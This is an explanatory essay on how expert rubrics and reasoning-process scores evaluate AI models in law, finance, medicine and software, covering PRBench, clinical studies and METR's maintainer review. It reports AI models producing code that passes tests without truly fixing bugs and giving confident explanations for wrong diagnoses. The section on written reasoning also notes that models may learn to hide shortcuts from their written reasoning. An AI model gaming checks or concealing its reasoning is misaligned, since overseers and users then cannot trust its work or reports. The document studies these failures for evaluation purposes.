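*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI project, is the largest public set of expert rubrics for law and finance. Its 182 contributors were lawyers with a law degree and finance experts with a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years' experience. They wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, based on questions that clients ask them or that they would ask a chatbot themselves. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns.

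Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, with 19,356 criteria in total. Authors weighted each criterion by first choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" (8 to 10 points) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), and then a number of points within that level. The middle positive level, 4 to 7 points, is for things that strengthen a response but aren't needed for it to be acceptable. This makes the weights less haphazard, since an author has to decide whether an omission would make the response unacceptable before choosing between 7 and 8 points.

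A second expert reviewed and edited every task, and an automatic check screened for breaches of the writing rules, such as criteria that bundle several tests or repeat one another. Staff also reviewed a random subset by hand. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed with 93.9%. With a median of 16 or 17 criteria per task, a typical rubric has about one disputed criterion. This last step can miss omissions, because an expert who agrees with every criterion may still think that the list lacks something essential.

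Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models in late 2025, with a language model as grader. The best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the "Hard" subsets, the best were 0.39 and 0.37, both from GPT-5 Pro. These subsets contain the half of the tasks on which the 20 models scored lowest on average, so the selection itself lowers the "Hard" scores.

Models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical advice. Their common failures were inaccurate legal or financial judgements, incomplete reasoning, and a lack of process transparency, the rubrics' term for showing the formulas, steps and sources that another professional would need to check the work. Models differed widely in some narrow areas. For example, GPT-5 scored 0.64 on criteria about international tax law, while Grok 4 scored 0.16.

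When Akyürek and colleagues published the benchmark at a leading language-processing conference in July 2026, the abstract still gave 0.39 and 0.37 as the top scores. In late 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led Scale AI's legal leaderboard with 61.2%, and Claude Fable 5.1 was among the models behind it with 58.8%. GPT-5 Pro has 49.9%, which matches its earlier result on all 500 legal tasks, so the leaderboard apparently covers the full set and isn't comparable with the 0.37. If so, the best legal score rose by 11 points in about a year.

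Claude Fable 5.2 (49.0%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (43.1%) unexpectedly score below GPT-5 Pro, although both are more than a year newer and lead general capability rankings. They may give worse legal advice, or they may write shorter answers that cover fewer of the listed points. Fable 5.2 may also have run at a lower reasoning setting than Fable 5.1. The leaderboard doesn't include enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

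### Five hard clinical cases

Ismail and colleagues published a much smaller study in July 2026. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios in their own specialties, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. For each scenario, the clinician drafted an ideal answer and broke it into criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed the result. The five rubrics have 184 criteria in total. Experts then graded one response per scenario from each of three models. No criteria were negative, so each response's score was the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.47, GPT-5.4 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37.

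The models passed 32% to 42% of the critical criteria and 80% to 90% of the trivial ones, a pattern Ismail and colleagues call an inversion of clinical priority. In one scenario, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against the admission diagnosis of heart failure, but all three models kept that diagnosis. In another, none of them identified that a combination of three common drugs had damaged the patient's kidneys.

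The evidence for this inversion is weaker than it looks, because only 10 criteria had a weight of 1, so the 80% pass rate means eight out of ten. Pass rates were 27% to 45% for the 44 criteria of weight 3, and 24% to 38% for the 21 of weight 4, about the same as for the critical ones. The models did well on the few trivial criteria, many of which were probably about format, and about equally badly on the rest.

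One task also accounts for much of the result. All the models failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria, and 33 of those 55 came from a case of a woman with pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), asthma and twins. That task had 38 critical criteria, so no model can have passed more than five of them. Claude passed 45 critical criteria in all, or 42%, so it must have passed at least 40 of the 70 in the other four tasks, or 57%. That is higher than its overall score but still poor for criteria a clinician calls critical.

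Finally, Ismail and colleagues kept a task only if the three models' mean score was below 0.60. Critical criteria carry 540 of the 768 points across the five rubrics, and trivial ones carry 10. Failing every trivial criterion would barely lower a model's score, so a task could pass this filter only if models failed a good share of the heavier criteria. The filter therefore helps produce both the inversion and the low averages. Ismail and colleagues present the study as a pilot and say that five tasks can't support conclusions about which model is better.

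### One expert's preferences

A rubric can present one person's taste as a field's standard. PRBench's published legal example concerns a man who filmed a police officer from his driveway and now faces a wiretapping charge. Police searched his house without a warrant, and his lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial. The rubric awards 10 points for citing a particular 2011 appeal court decision, which seems fair. It also classes any mention of pretrial motions or defences "such as suppression of evidence" as critically detrimental. The rubric's author presumably saw these as irrelevant padding, but another defence lawyer might include them in a first draft because of the warrantless search.

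The most direct way to test how much scores depend on the rubric is to have several experts independently write rubrics for the same task, then grade the same responses with each. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) did this with a model instead of experts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three separate rubrics for each coding task, and a grader scored 400 code changes five times under each rubric. The standard deviation was 0.020 across repeated gradings with one rubric and 0.081 between rubrics, about four times as much. Repeating the grading many times with a single rubric would not have revealed this larger source of variation. Rubrics by human experts might differ more or less than three drafts from one model.

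Evaluators can also compare a rubric with the verdicts practitioners give without one. For its benchmark, *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) correlated each rubric criterion with a simple decision to accept or reject the report. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.55. A criterion near the bottom of that range may still matter, but its author should be able to explain why reviewers were wrong to ignore it.

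### Good answers that the rubric leaves out

Many rubrics begin with one expert's ideal answer, as in the clinical study, which makes it easy to mistake that expert's approach for the only valid one. *Rubricon* (2026) tried having a model add criteria by comparing responses with an expert's reference answer, but the added criteria often required incidental details from that answer.

The pre-eclampsia case may be an example. Labetalol is a standard drug for high blood pressure in pregnancy, but it can narrow the airways of people with asthma. All three models called it contraindicated, whereas the rubric required them to call it relatively contraindicated and weigh the benefit against the risk. Ismail and colleagues support this requirement with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received the drug intravenously during their stay for delivery. The study shows that some clinicians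 use labetalol in these patients, but not that avoiding it is a mistake. A response that chose another drug from the start could have lost many later points for that same decision.

Law examiners have long had to grade answers that depart from the expected solution. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, recommends giving alternative solutions their own paths through the rubric and judging follow-on errors against the candidate's earlier decision. A student who picks a defensible but less common reading of a contract can then earn points for reasoning correctly from it.

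Anna's rubric also needs a second path. The IRS lets people on extended duty in the armed forces, the Foreign Service or the intelligence community suspend the five-year period for up to ten years. An answer that asks about her job before naming any date would miss the 8 points, although the question is sensible.

To find such gaps, evaluators can collect several different responses that practitioners accept, grade them all, and look at every lost point. *RubricCraft* (2026) illustrates this with a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers, which will be wrong as soon as the data change. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both full marks, and this fault is hard to notice until the two attempts are side by side.

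Some tasks have too many good answers for a rubric to list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that on some expert legal tasks, comparing two responses with each other worked much better than scoring each against a rubric.

### Credit for length

If a rubric has only positive criteria, adding another paragraph can never lower the score and may raise it. PRBench's published finance example has 17 criteria, all positive. Six of them, worth 48 of the 124 points, require a set number of items from a list, such as at least five key assumptions or at least three measures to monitor. A treasurer dealing with a cash crisis might prefer a shorter list with only the most important items.

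HealthBench Professional corrects for length with the formula

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

where length is in characters and c is 0.0000294, so each extra 1,000 characters costs 2.9 percentage points. This can change which model wins. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 67.9% before the correction and 57.8% after it, when answering without extended reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1% after the correction with answers averaging about 3,100 characters, which implies about 62% before it. Opus was therefore ahead by nearly six points and ended up about one point behind.

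The correction may not be fair, because an answer may be longer for good reasons. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two models whose answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters had almost equal mean scores, at 0.875 and 0.868. The graders apparently rewarded answers for covering more points, and within a question those answers tended to be longer. These were short exam answers, so the result may not apply to a three-page letter.

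A cleaner check is to change only the instruction about length while keeping the model and the case the same. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* had two models answer the same cases under three different length instructions and estimated how much the score rose with length. An expert can then read the longer answers and judge whether the extra points came from content a colleague would want.

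### Arbitrary weights

If Anna's adviser had given the deadline 4 points instead of 8, answer A would have scored 6/10, or 60%, instead of 43%. Tax law doesn't determine which weight is right. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians set the weights without stating a rationale or formally linking them to the medical evidence. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because several minor or overlapping criteria can then outweigh an essential one (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026).

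Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow a test from the psychology of personnel selection. A panel of N experts votes on whether each criterion is essential. If n of them say yes, its content validity ratio is

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

which is +1 if all agree and −1 if none do. With five experts and one yes vote, it is −0.6. The evaluator then checks whether the criteria with higher ratios also have larger weights. Of 48 expert-written rubrics for office and computing tasks on which this was possible, 10 ran the wrong way, with more points on the less essential criteria. Across all 60 rubrics in the study, a response that failed the lightest of the essential criteria could still keep 95% of the points on average.

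GPT-5.5 played the five expert personas on the panel, so the 10 rubrics are ones on which a model disagreed with the human author, who may sometimes have been right. The method would work as well with five real tax advisers, who would probably need less than an hour for a rubric of 17 criteria.

The choice of weights matters less for ranking models than for measuring how good each one is. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, recalculated its results under several other weightings. No model moved by more than one place, and Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, never fell below 0.944. In the consulting benchmark, the order of three agents also stayed the same under four alternative weightings. A claim that one model did better than another therefore deserves some trust, but a claim that a model is 43% as good as an expert calls for caution.

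### Errors that nobody listed

The survey of rubric research suggests that negative criteria can be easier to write than positive ones, because mistakes vary less than good answers. The evidence from medicine is discouraging. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions. For each of 13 kinds of clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, they used a second model to plant one error in an otherwise unchanged copy of each answer where that kind applied. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

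The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the original beat the damaged copy 59.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The rubrics were particularly bad at detecting some errors clinicians agreed were serious, including wrong doses and wrong thresholds. On HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the rubrics did barely better than chance.

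The same thing would happen to Anna. The IRS requires her to report the sale if she receives a form recording it, even if she can exclude all of the gain. A response that told her she never needs to report an excluded gain would lose no points, because no criterion mentions reporting.

Planting errors is a good way to test any rubric before using it, and an expert can do it by hand. The adviser could take her own ideal letter, change August 2027 to August 2029, and see whether the score falls. Fixing a rubric that misses errors is harder. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria for each kind of error, detection rose to 91% for invented evidence and 62% for wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. They also checked every claim in an answer against web searches, which caught most of the planted errors the rubrics had missed but also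 flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked whether those claims were right.

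## Judging the steps of the reasoning as well as the answer

A response can reach the right conclusion by a method that a practitioner would reject. Process scoring means grading the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Medicine has the most developed instruments for this because medical teachers were already grading how trainees reason. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, distinguishes the outcome of reasoning from the logic leading to it, and says that the vast majority of models focus on the outcome.

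### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose a man of 67 has diabetes and a fatty liver, and a doctor asks a model whether he is at high risk of advanced liver scarring. Doctors often estimate this risk with a score called FIB-4:

FIB-4 = age × AST / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are liver enzymes measured in the blood, and platelets are cells that help blood clot. His AST is 44, his ALT 49 and his platelet count 230, so his score is 67 × 44 / (230 × 7), or 1.83. A score below 1.3 usually means low risk and a score above 2.67 high risk. Because the score rises with age, doctors commonly use 2.0 instead of 1.3 for people aged 65 and over, which puts him at low risk.

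| Answer | Steps | What the model does | Final-answer mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Calculates 1.83 and uses the cut-off for his age | 1 |
| Right | Unsound | Says that nearly normal enzymes rule out scarring | 1 |
| Wrong | Sound | Correctly calculates 3.24 from a false platelet count of 130 | 0 |
| Wrong | Unsound | Says that diabetes with a fatty liver always means scarring | 0 |

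Scoring only the final answer gives the claim about enzymes the same mark as the proper calculation. But people with normal enzymes can have advanced scarring, so a model that reasons this way will eventually reassure a patient who has it.

It also gives the calculation based on a false platelet count the same score of zero as the generalisation about diabetes. Platelets sometimes clump in the tube, which makes the machine undercount them. In that case the model's reasoning was fine, and the doctor needs a new blood sample.

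### Three clinical instruments

R-IDEA, an instrument from medical education, scores reasoning out of 10. Up to four points are for a summary that interprets the findings. Up to two points each are for the differential diagnosis (a prioritised list of conditions that could explain the findings), an explanation of how the findings support the diagnosis, and the consideration of alternatives. A score of 6 or more counts as high-quality reasoning. Full marks for the summary and the explanation add up to 6, so a response can reach that threshold without considering any other disease. A well-argued case for the wrong disease can also score highly.

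In September 2026, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*, proposed scales from 1 to 5 with a written description, or anchor, for each score. The scales cover seven domains, including factual accuracy, the handling of uncertainty and safety. The domain for the reasoning process has four scales of its own:

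- **Validity:** whether the evidence supports each step. A 3 allows one or two questionable inferences that don't change the main conclusion.
- **Coherence:** whether a reader can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.
- **Efficiency:** whether repetition or irrelevant material gets in the way. Length alone doesn't lower the score.
- **Completeness:** whether the critical steps are there. Leaving out one that materially weakens or changes the conclusion means a 2.

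The response that uses the enzymes to rule out scarring might get a 4 for coherence, because it is easy to follow, but a 2 for both validity and completeness. Jiang and colleagues say that a correct answer with invalid or incomplete reasoning should score poorly on the relevant scales. They also want raters to credit other defensible routes to the same decision. Nobody has yet tested whether two doctors using these scales would give similar scores. An expert has to list the findings and actions that matter in each case before anyone can apply the scales to it.

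*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, published in November 2026, divides the reasoning into six stages and scores each separately. Its hardest level has 365 items, each with a real laboratory report and little or no background, and the model has to work out what the clinical problem is. One item concerns liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease, so the invented case above can illustrate the stages. The scores are means over ten models the team tested in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

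| Stage | What a good response does in the liver case | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Picks out his age, diabetes, fatty liver and raised enzymes from a long report | 0.770 |
| Calculation | Realises that the report allows a FIB-4 score and gets 1.83 | 0.392 |
| Matching evidence | Recognises a question about scarring, states the cut-offs and names a guideline | 0.165 |
| Applying evidence | Uses 2.0 because he is 67, and concludes that his risk is low | 0.366 |
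| Recommendation | Advises repeating the score in a year or two, without a referral now | 0.160 |
| Avoiding critical errors | Doesn't alter a result or treat a scan he never had as normal | 0.955 |

The low score for matching evidence is partly due to the test's design. The prompts asked for an interpretation of the case, but the criteria also required the response to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline. A model could therefore apply the correct rule and lose points for not citing it. All ten models scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which is consistent with their often leaving out the citation. Hospitals may well want citations, so a test that scores them should ask for them in the prompt.

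This doesn't explain the 0.160 for recommendations. Ignorance of the guidelines doesn't explain it either, since the same models correctly answered 97.5% to 99.7% of multiple-choice questions about guidelines. However, no doctors took the test, so nobody knows how many of the recommendations on the physicians' list a competent colleague would have written down. Physicians also disagreed most about whether a response had applied the evidence properly, the stage that depends most on clinical judgement. Each physician's agreement with a reference based on their colleagues' judgements was 0.48 to 0.69 after correction for chance.

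### Asking for the missing test

The liver case comes with all the necessary results, but in practice a doctor has to decide which results to get. In July 2026, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues) tested models on this with 20 difficult blood cancer cases. A haematologist wrote the cases, and seven colleagues helped to review them. Each case has three rounds. In the first, the patient arrives at a clinic, and the model can request basic tests. The second adds scans and biopsies, and the third adds full pathology and genetic results. At every turn, the model either requests one item or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

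The best of 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the mean was 56.3%. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 25.7% in the third, where the genetic results that guide treatment became available. Several requested only one or two items before answering. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69, but this could be because more capable models both request more tests and interpret them better.

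Seventeen of the models showed their full reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,008 of these traces on an adapted version of R-IDEA and marked reasoning errors. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 50. The mean R-IDEA score was 8.22 out of 10, and 91.1% of the traces reached the threshold of 6.

Claude found errors in 89 of the 1,008 evaluations, or 8.8%. The most common were stopping the search after finding one plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis before verifying it (premature closure), and sticking to a first impression despite contrary evidence (anchoring). With three rounds in each of 20 cases, error rates ranged from 1.7% (about 1 trace in 60) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 5 to 26.7% (about 16 in 60) for Qwen3 Next 80B. Two of the three models with the lowest rate have the same developer as Claude,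 the annotator, and a check of 50 traces is too small to rule out bias in their favour.

An error rate of 8.8% is compatible with a mean accuracy of 56.3% because the annotators deliberately did not count incomplete workups, missed findings or wrong diagnoses, which the benchmark scored elsewhere. They also judged each trace by the information the model had at the time, so a model that never ordered a genetic test could still make no errors in reasoning about the results it did have. To detect the omitted test, an evaluator has to compare the model's requests with what an expert would have requested.

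Some of the apparent anchoring may come from stricter scoring in later rounds. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still not fully right in the third round. But 156 of the 307 that started out correct also lost full credit. In one case, 26 of 29 models lost it, typically because they correctly updated the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia but didn't give the complete subtype and risk class. A haematologist needs those details to choose a treatment, so requiring them is reasonable, but the fall in scores doesn't show that the models reasoned worse as they received more information.

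Braitsch and colleagues compare these errors with those of inexperienced doctors and argue that making models larger is unlikely to fix them on its own. But no doctors worked through the cases, and newer models tended to do better.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong diagnoses

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, removed information from cases instead of letting models request it. They made five versions of each of 40 case reports of rare conditions. The first was complete, and the second left out only the name of the disease. The third also left out the strongest clue, and the fourth left out the two strongest. The fifth removed or generalised major clues such as the patient's age, the timing of symptoms and findings specific to the disease. Two physicians and two senior medical interns gave a total of 5,600 scores to the responses of two models, on seven dimensions that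 included diagnostic precision, use of evidence and communication.

GPT-4o mini diagnosed 95.0% of the complete cases correctly but only 32.5% of the most heavily masked ones. On those, it still scored 0.881 out of 1 for communication, but only 0.453 for diagnostic precision. Its scores for depth of justification never fell below 0.50, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The accuracy of HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, fell from 77.5% to 22.5%, but its explanations got visibly worse when it failed, so readers had more warning.

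Part of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable. Without the main clues, the rare disease may no longer be the most likely diagnosis, and a doctor might well miss it too. Some of the wrong answers may therefore follow from sound steps, like the calculation from a false platelet count. Ajmal M. and colleagues didn't give the masked cases to doctors, so the size of this effect is unknown. The confident tone is harder to defend, since a careful doctor would say that there was too little information.

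The correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 59 of GPT-4o mini's 86 wrong answers and 44 of HuatuoGPT-o1's 100. This distinction helps developers because a model that mentions the right disease but leaves it out of the final answer needs a different fix from one that never mentions it. But a program identified these cases by searching the text, and a brief mention in a long list of diseases is weak evidence that the model nearly got the answer.

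Model graders also accepted fluent but faulty explanations. GPT-4o mini approved 47.9% of 142 responses that the human panel had failed, even though it had the correct diagnosis to compare them with. Both tested models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to current models. The method would work just as well on those, although the panel spent an estimated 1,000 hours on the project.

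### A test of procedure outside medicine

If models are generally weak at following expert procedures, they should also be weak at it in other fields. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can reconstruct and apply the decision procedures of nine well-known investors. Warren Buffett, for example, first asks whether he understands the business. He has said that he doesn't understand pharmaceutical companies, so anyone applying his procedure to one should reject it immediately. A model that goes on to analyse the company's share price has failed, even if the analysis is good.

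The benchmark's composite score is a weighted average of ratings for the order of the steps, the conditions for stopping, the sources, the investor's way of thinking, and the avoidance of other investors' ideas. On questions about reconstructing a procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.932 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.906, which leaves little room to improve. In an earlier pilot, older models scored 16 points lower on procedural questions than on factual ones, but this gap disappeared with the newer models.

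Chen and Qu therefore added a measure that scores each step of the procedure, called a gate. A gate that the response never mentions scores 0. Otherwise its score is

(name + verdict + elements) / 3

where name is 1, verdict is 1 if the model correctly says whether the gate leads to rejection, and elements is the share of the required details that the response includes. A model that mentions Buffett's first gate, wrongly lets the drug company through, and gives half of the details scores (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.5.

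On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.770 for reconstructing procedures and 0.574 for applying them to new scenarios, although its composite score on the new scenarios was 0.952. GPT-5.5 scored 0.774 and 0.597 for the same two tasks. The models usually named the gates but got verdicts wrong or left out details. This looks like a procedural weakness hidden by good prose, which is also how Chen and Qu interpret it.

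The evidence for this is thin. The scenario results come from 12 questions, and no human has checked the step-level grading. The composite and the step-level score measure different things, so the gap between 0.952 and 0.574 doesn't show how much procedure the model lacks. Professional investors might also leave out some of the required details, but none took the test. The models answered from memory, and some failures probably come from not remembering what an investor wrote. In a pilot with ten questions and two inexpensive models, giving the models the relevant source raised the composite by 3 and 7 points.

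Chen and Qu also claim that there is a procedural gap of about 15 to 30 points in finance, medicine and law. The figures come from other benchmarks and measure different things. The medical figure compares questions that need one step with questions that need several, and the legal one compares recalling rules with applying them. A financial figure of 30 points is the gap between human experts and the best model in a 2021 study. None of these comparisons tests the same current models on matched factual and procedural tasks, so they don't establish a deficit common to the three fields. InvestPhilBench adds a preliminary result from one more field.

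### A system that diagnosed better than doctors

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study with contrasting results. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the system used in the study, Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Both MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches. On more typical cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

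*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, explains that several simulated doctors propose, debate and check diagnoses before the system settles on one. The system also weighs the expected value of each test against its cost. According to Microsoft, this cut the estimated cost of testing to between a third and a half of what existing systems spent.

The comparison is fairer than Microsoft's first one. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that MAI-DxO had diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases. The 21 doctors tested there scored 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In the 2026 study, physicians scored 22% without references. Allowing references added 14 points but still left them far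 behind.

The journal publishes unusual cases, which might favour a system that remembers very many rare diseases. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where MAI-DxO also led by 33 points. Another objection, which 박 attributes to the news site TechCrunch, is that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whereas the physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners. The study therefore doesn't show that MAI-DxO is better than a specialist team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation also can't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

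Despite these limits, the result is strong evidence that systems built from language models can gather clinical information well. Braitsch and colleagues gave each model the same simple instructions, without a panel to challenge its first idea, so the set-up may partly explain why the models sought information poorly. Those models also had to classify blood cancers in detail and plan treatment, whereas MAI-DxO's headline figures cover only diagnosis.

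The physicians' 36% also shows why other hard tests need a human baseline, which is the score that accepted human work gets under the same review. Without one, there is no way to tell whether a model that scores 68% on difficult blood cancers is better or worse than a haematologist.

MAI-DxO's 83% score measures only whether its final diagnoses were correct, so it may have reached some of them through unsound steps. This matters less than on a multiple-choice exam, because a system that fails to order an essential test will often miss the diagnosis. Evaluators would still need to score the process to find cases where the system ordered the right test for a bad reason or skipped a safety check that did not affect the diagnosis.

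### What written reasoning can't show

All the process scores above are based on text that a model wrote, which may not describe how it reached its answer. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues say that their scales measure "expressed" reasoning. They cite research in which models often wrongly predicted how a change to the prompt would affect their own answers, so a model's account of itself is only supplementary evidence.

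Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to take them without mentioning them. Its reasoning then looks better although its behaviour hasn't improved.

An expert can still judge the text as a document. A pharmacist who wants a worked calculation on the chart needs one that is correct and complete, even if the model wrote it after choosing the dose. A good score then means the explanation would pass review, but the model may reason differently about the next patient.

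Jiang and colleagues say that testing what drives an answer requires changing the evidence or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In the liver case, an evaluator could change the man's age from 67 to 60. His FIB-4 score falls to 1.64, but the ordinary cut-off of 1.3 now applies, so his risk is no longer low and he needs a second test. If a model's explanation includes the age rule when the man is 67, but its answer is still "low risk" when he is 60, the explanation probably didn't determine the answer. Because answers vary between attempts, the evaluator should run both versions several times. The evaluator should also change something irrelevant, such as the patient's name, to check that the answer stays the same.

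## Having experts review work that has passed an automatic check

Programmers and mathematicians can leave part of the reading to a computer, but doctors have no program that can confirm a diagnosis, so they have to read all of a model's clinical reasoning to judge it. Programmers write tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare what it does with what it should do. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have software check every step. If experts still reject work that has passed, either they are applying a standard that the check leaves out or the check is faulty.

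### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem and writes a code change, which an automatic grader then tests. In a real project, a maintainer would then decide whether to accept the change.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, added this second step in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the tasks. Two of them work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each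 one. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, although projects normally require tests, so the review was lenient in this respect.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of them this time. METR uses this figure as a human baseline and divides by it:

adjusted rate = share of AI changes accepted / 0.68

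A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

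The division gives the right answer if maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they also accept one bad change in ten, a model with 34% of its changes accepted has produced good changes about 41% of the time, so its adjusted rate of 50% is too high. Other flaws have the opposite effect. For example, maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the models' adjusted rates too low.

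The baseline is also imprecise, because it is based on only 47 changes and has a standard error of about 7 points. It could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even a baseline of 55% would leave an average gap of about 16 points, so noise in the maintainers' decisions can't explain the whole gap.

### Why maintainers said no

METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the last kind is a matter of taste, and even then maintainers have good reasons to be strict, because they have to look after the code for years.

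The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

A second measure makes it less likely that maintainers were rejecting good work over minor problems. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and METR counted a rating of 80% or more as a pass. About 85% of the human-written changes passed, but the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automatic tests.

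The study provides only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the difference had the opposite sign.

METR warns against reading the results as a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected for its style can fix it and resubmit. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were small, with human changes averaging about 17 lines, so the study provides little evidence about larger ones.

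OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Newer models pass more tests, but the pass rate doesn't measure how many of their changes a maintainer would accept. The same audit also found that the tests were often at fault.

### Tests that reject correct code

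Suppose a program that counts the days between two dates crashes whenever one of them is 29 February. One model stops the crash by making the program return zero, which is wrong but passes a test that checks only for crashes. Another model gets the count right but words the error message for invalid dates differently from the original developer, so its change fails a test that requires the original wording, even though the task never mentioned it.

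The audit found both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and separately five experienced software engineers reviewed each one. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34%). Some tests required details that the prompt didn't give, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

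OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark. The leading model's score of 80.3% is also hard to interpret. If about 30% of tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so the model must have passed many broken tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original code, or benefited from tests that checked too little.

The true number of lax tests may be higher still, because the filter relied partly on how models had failed, and a test that accepts bad code produces no failure. Evaluators who want to measure the quality of the tests should therefore give experts a random sample of passes and another of failures. METR did a small version of this on SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes and found that the grader had rejected a valid change for one of 27 problems. With so few cases, the true share of such problems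 could be close to a fifth.

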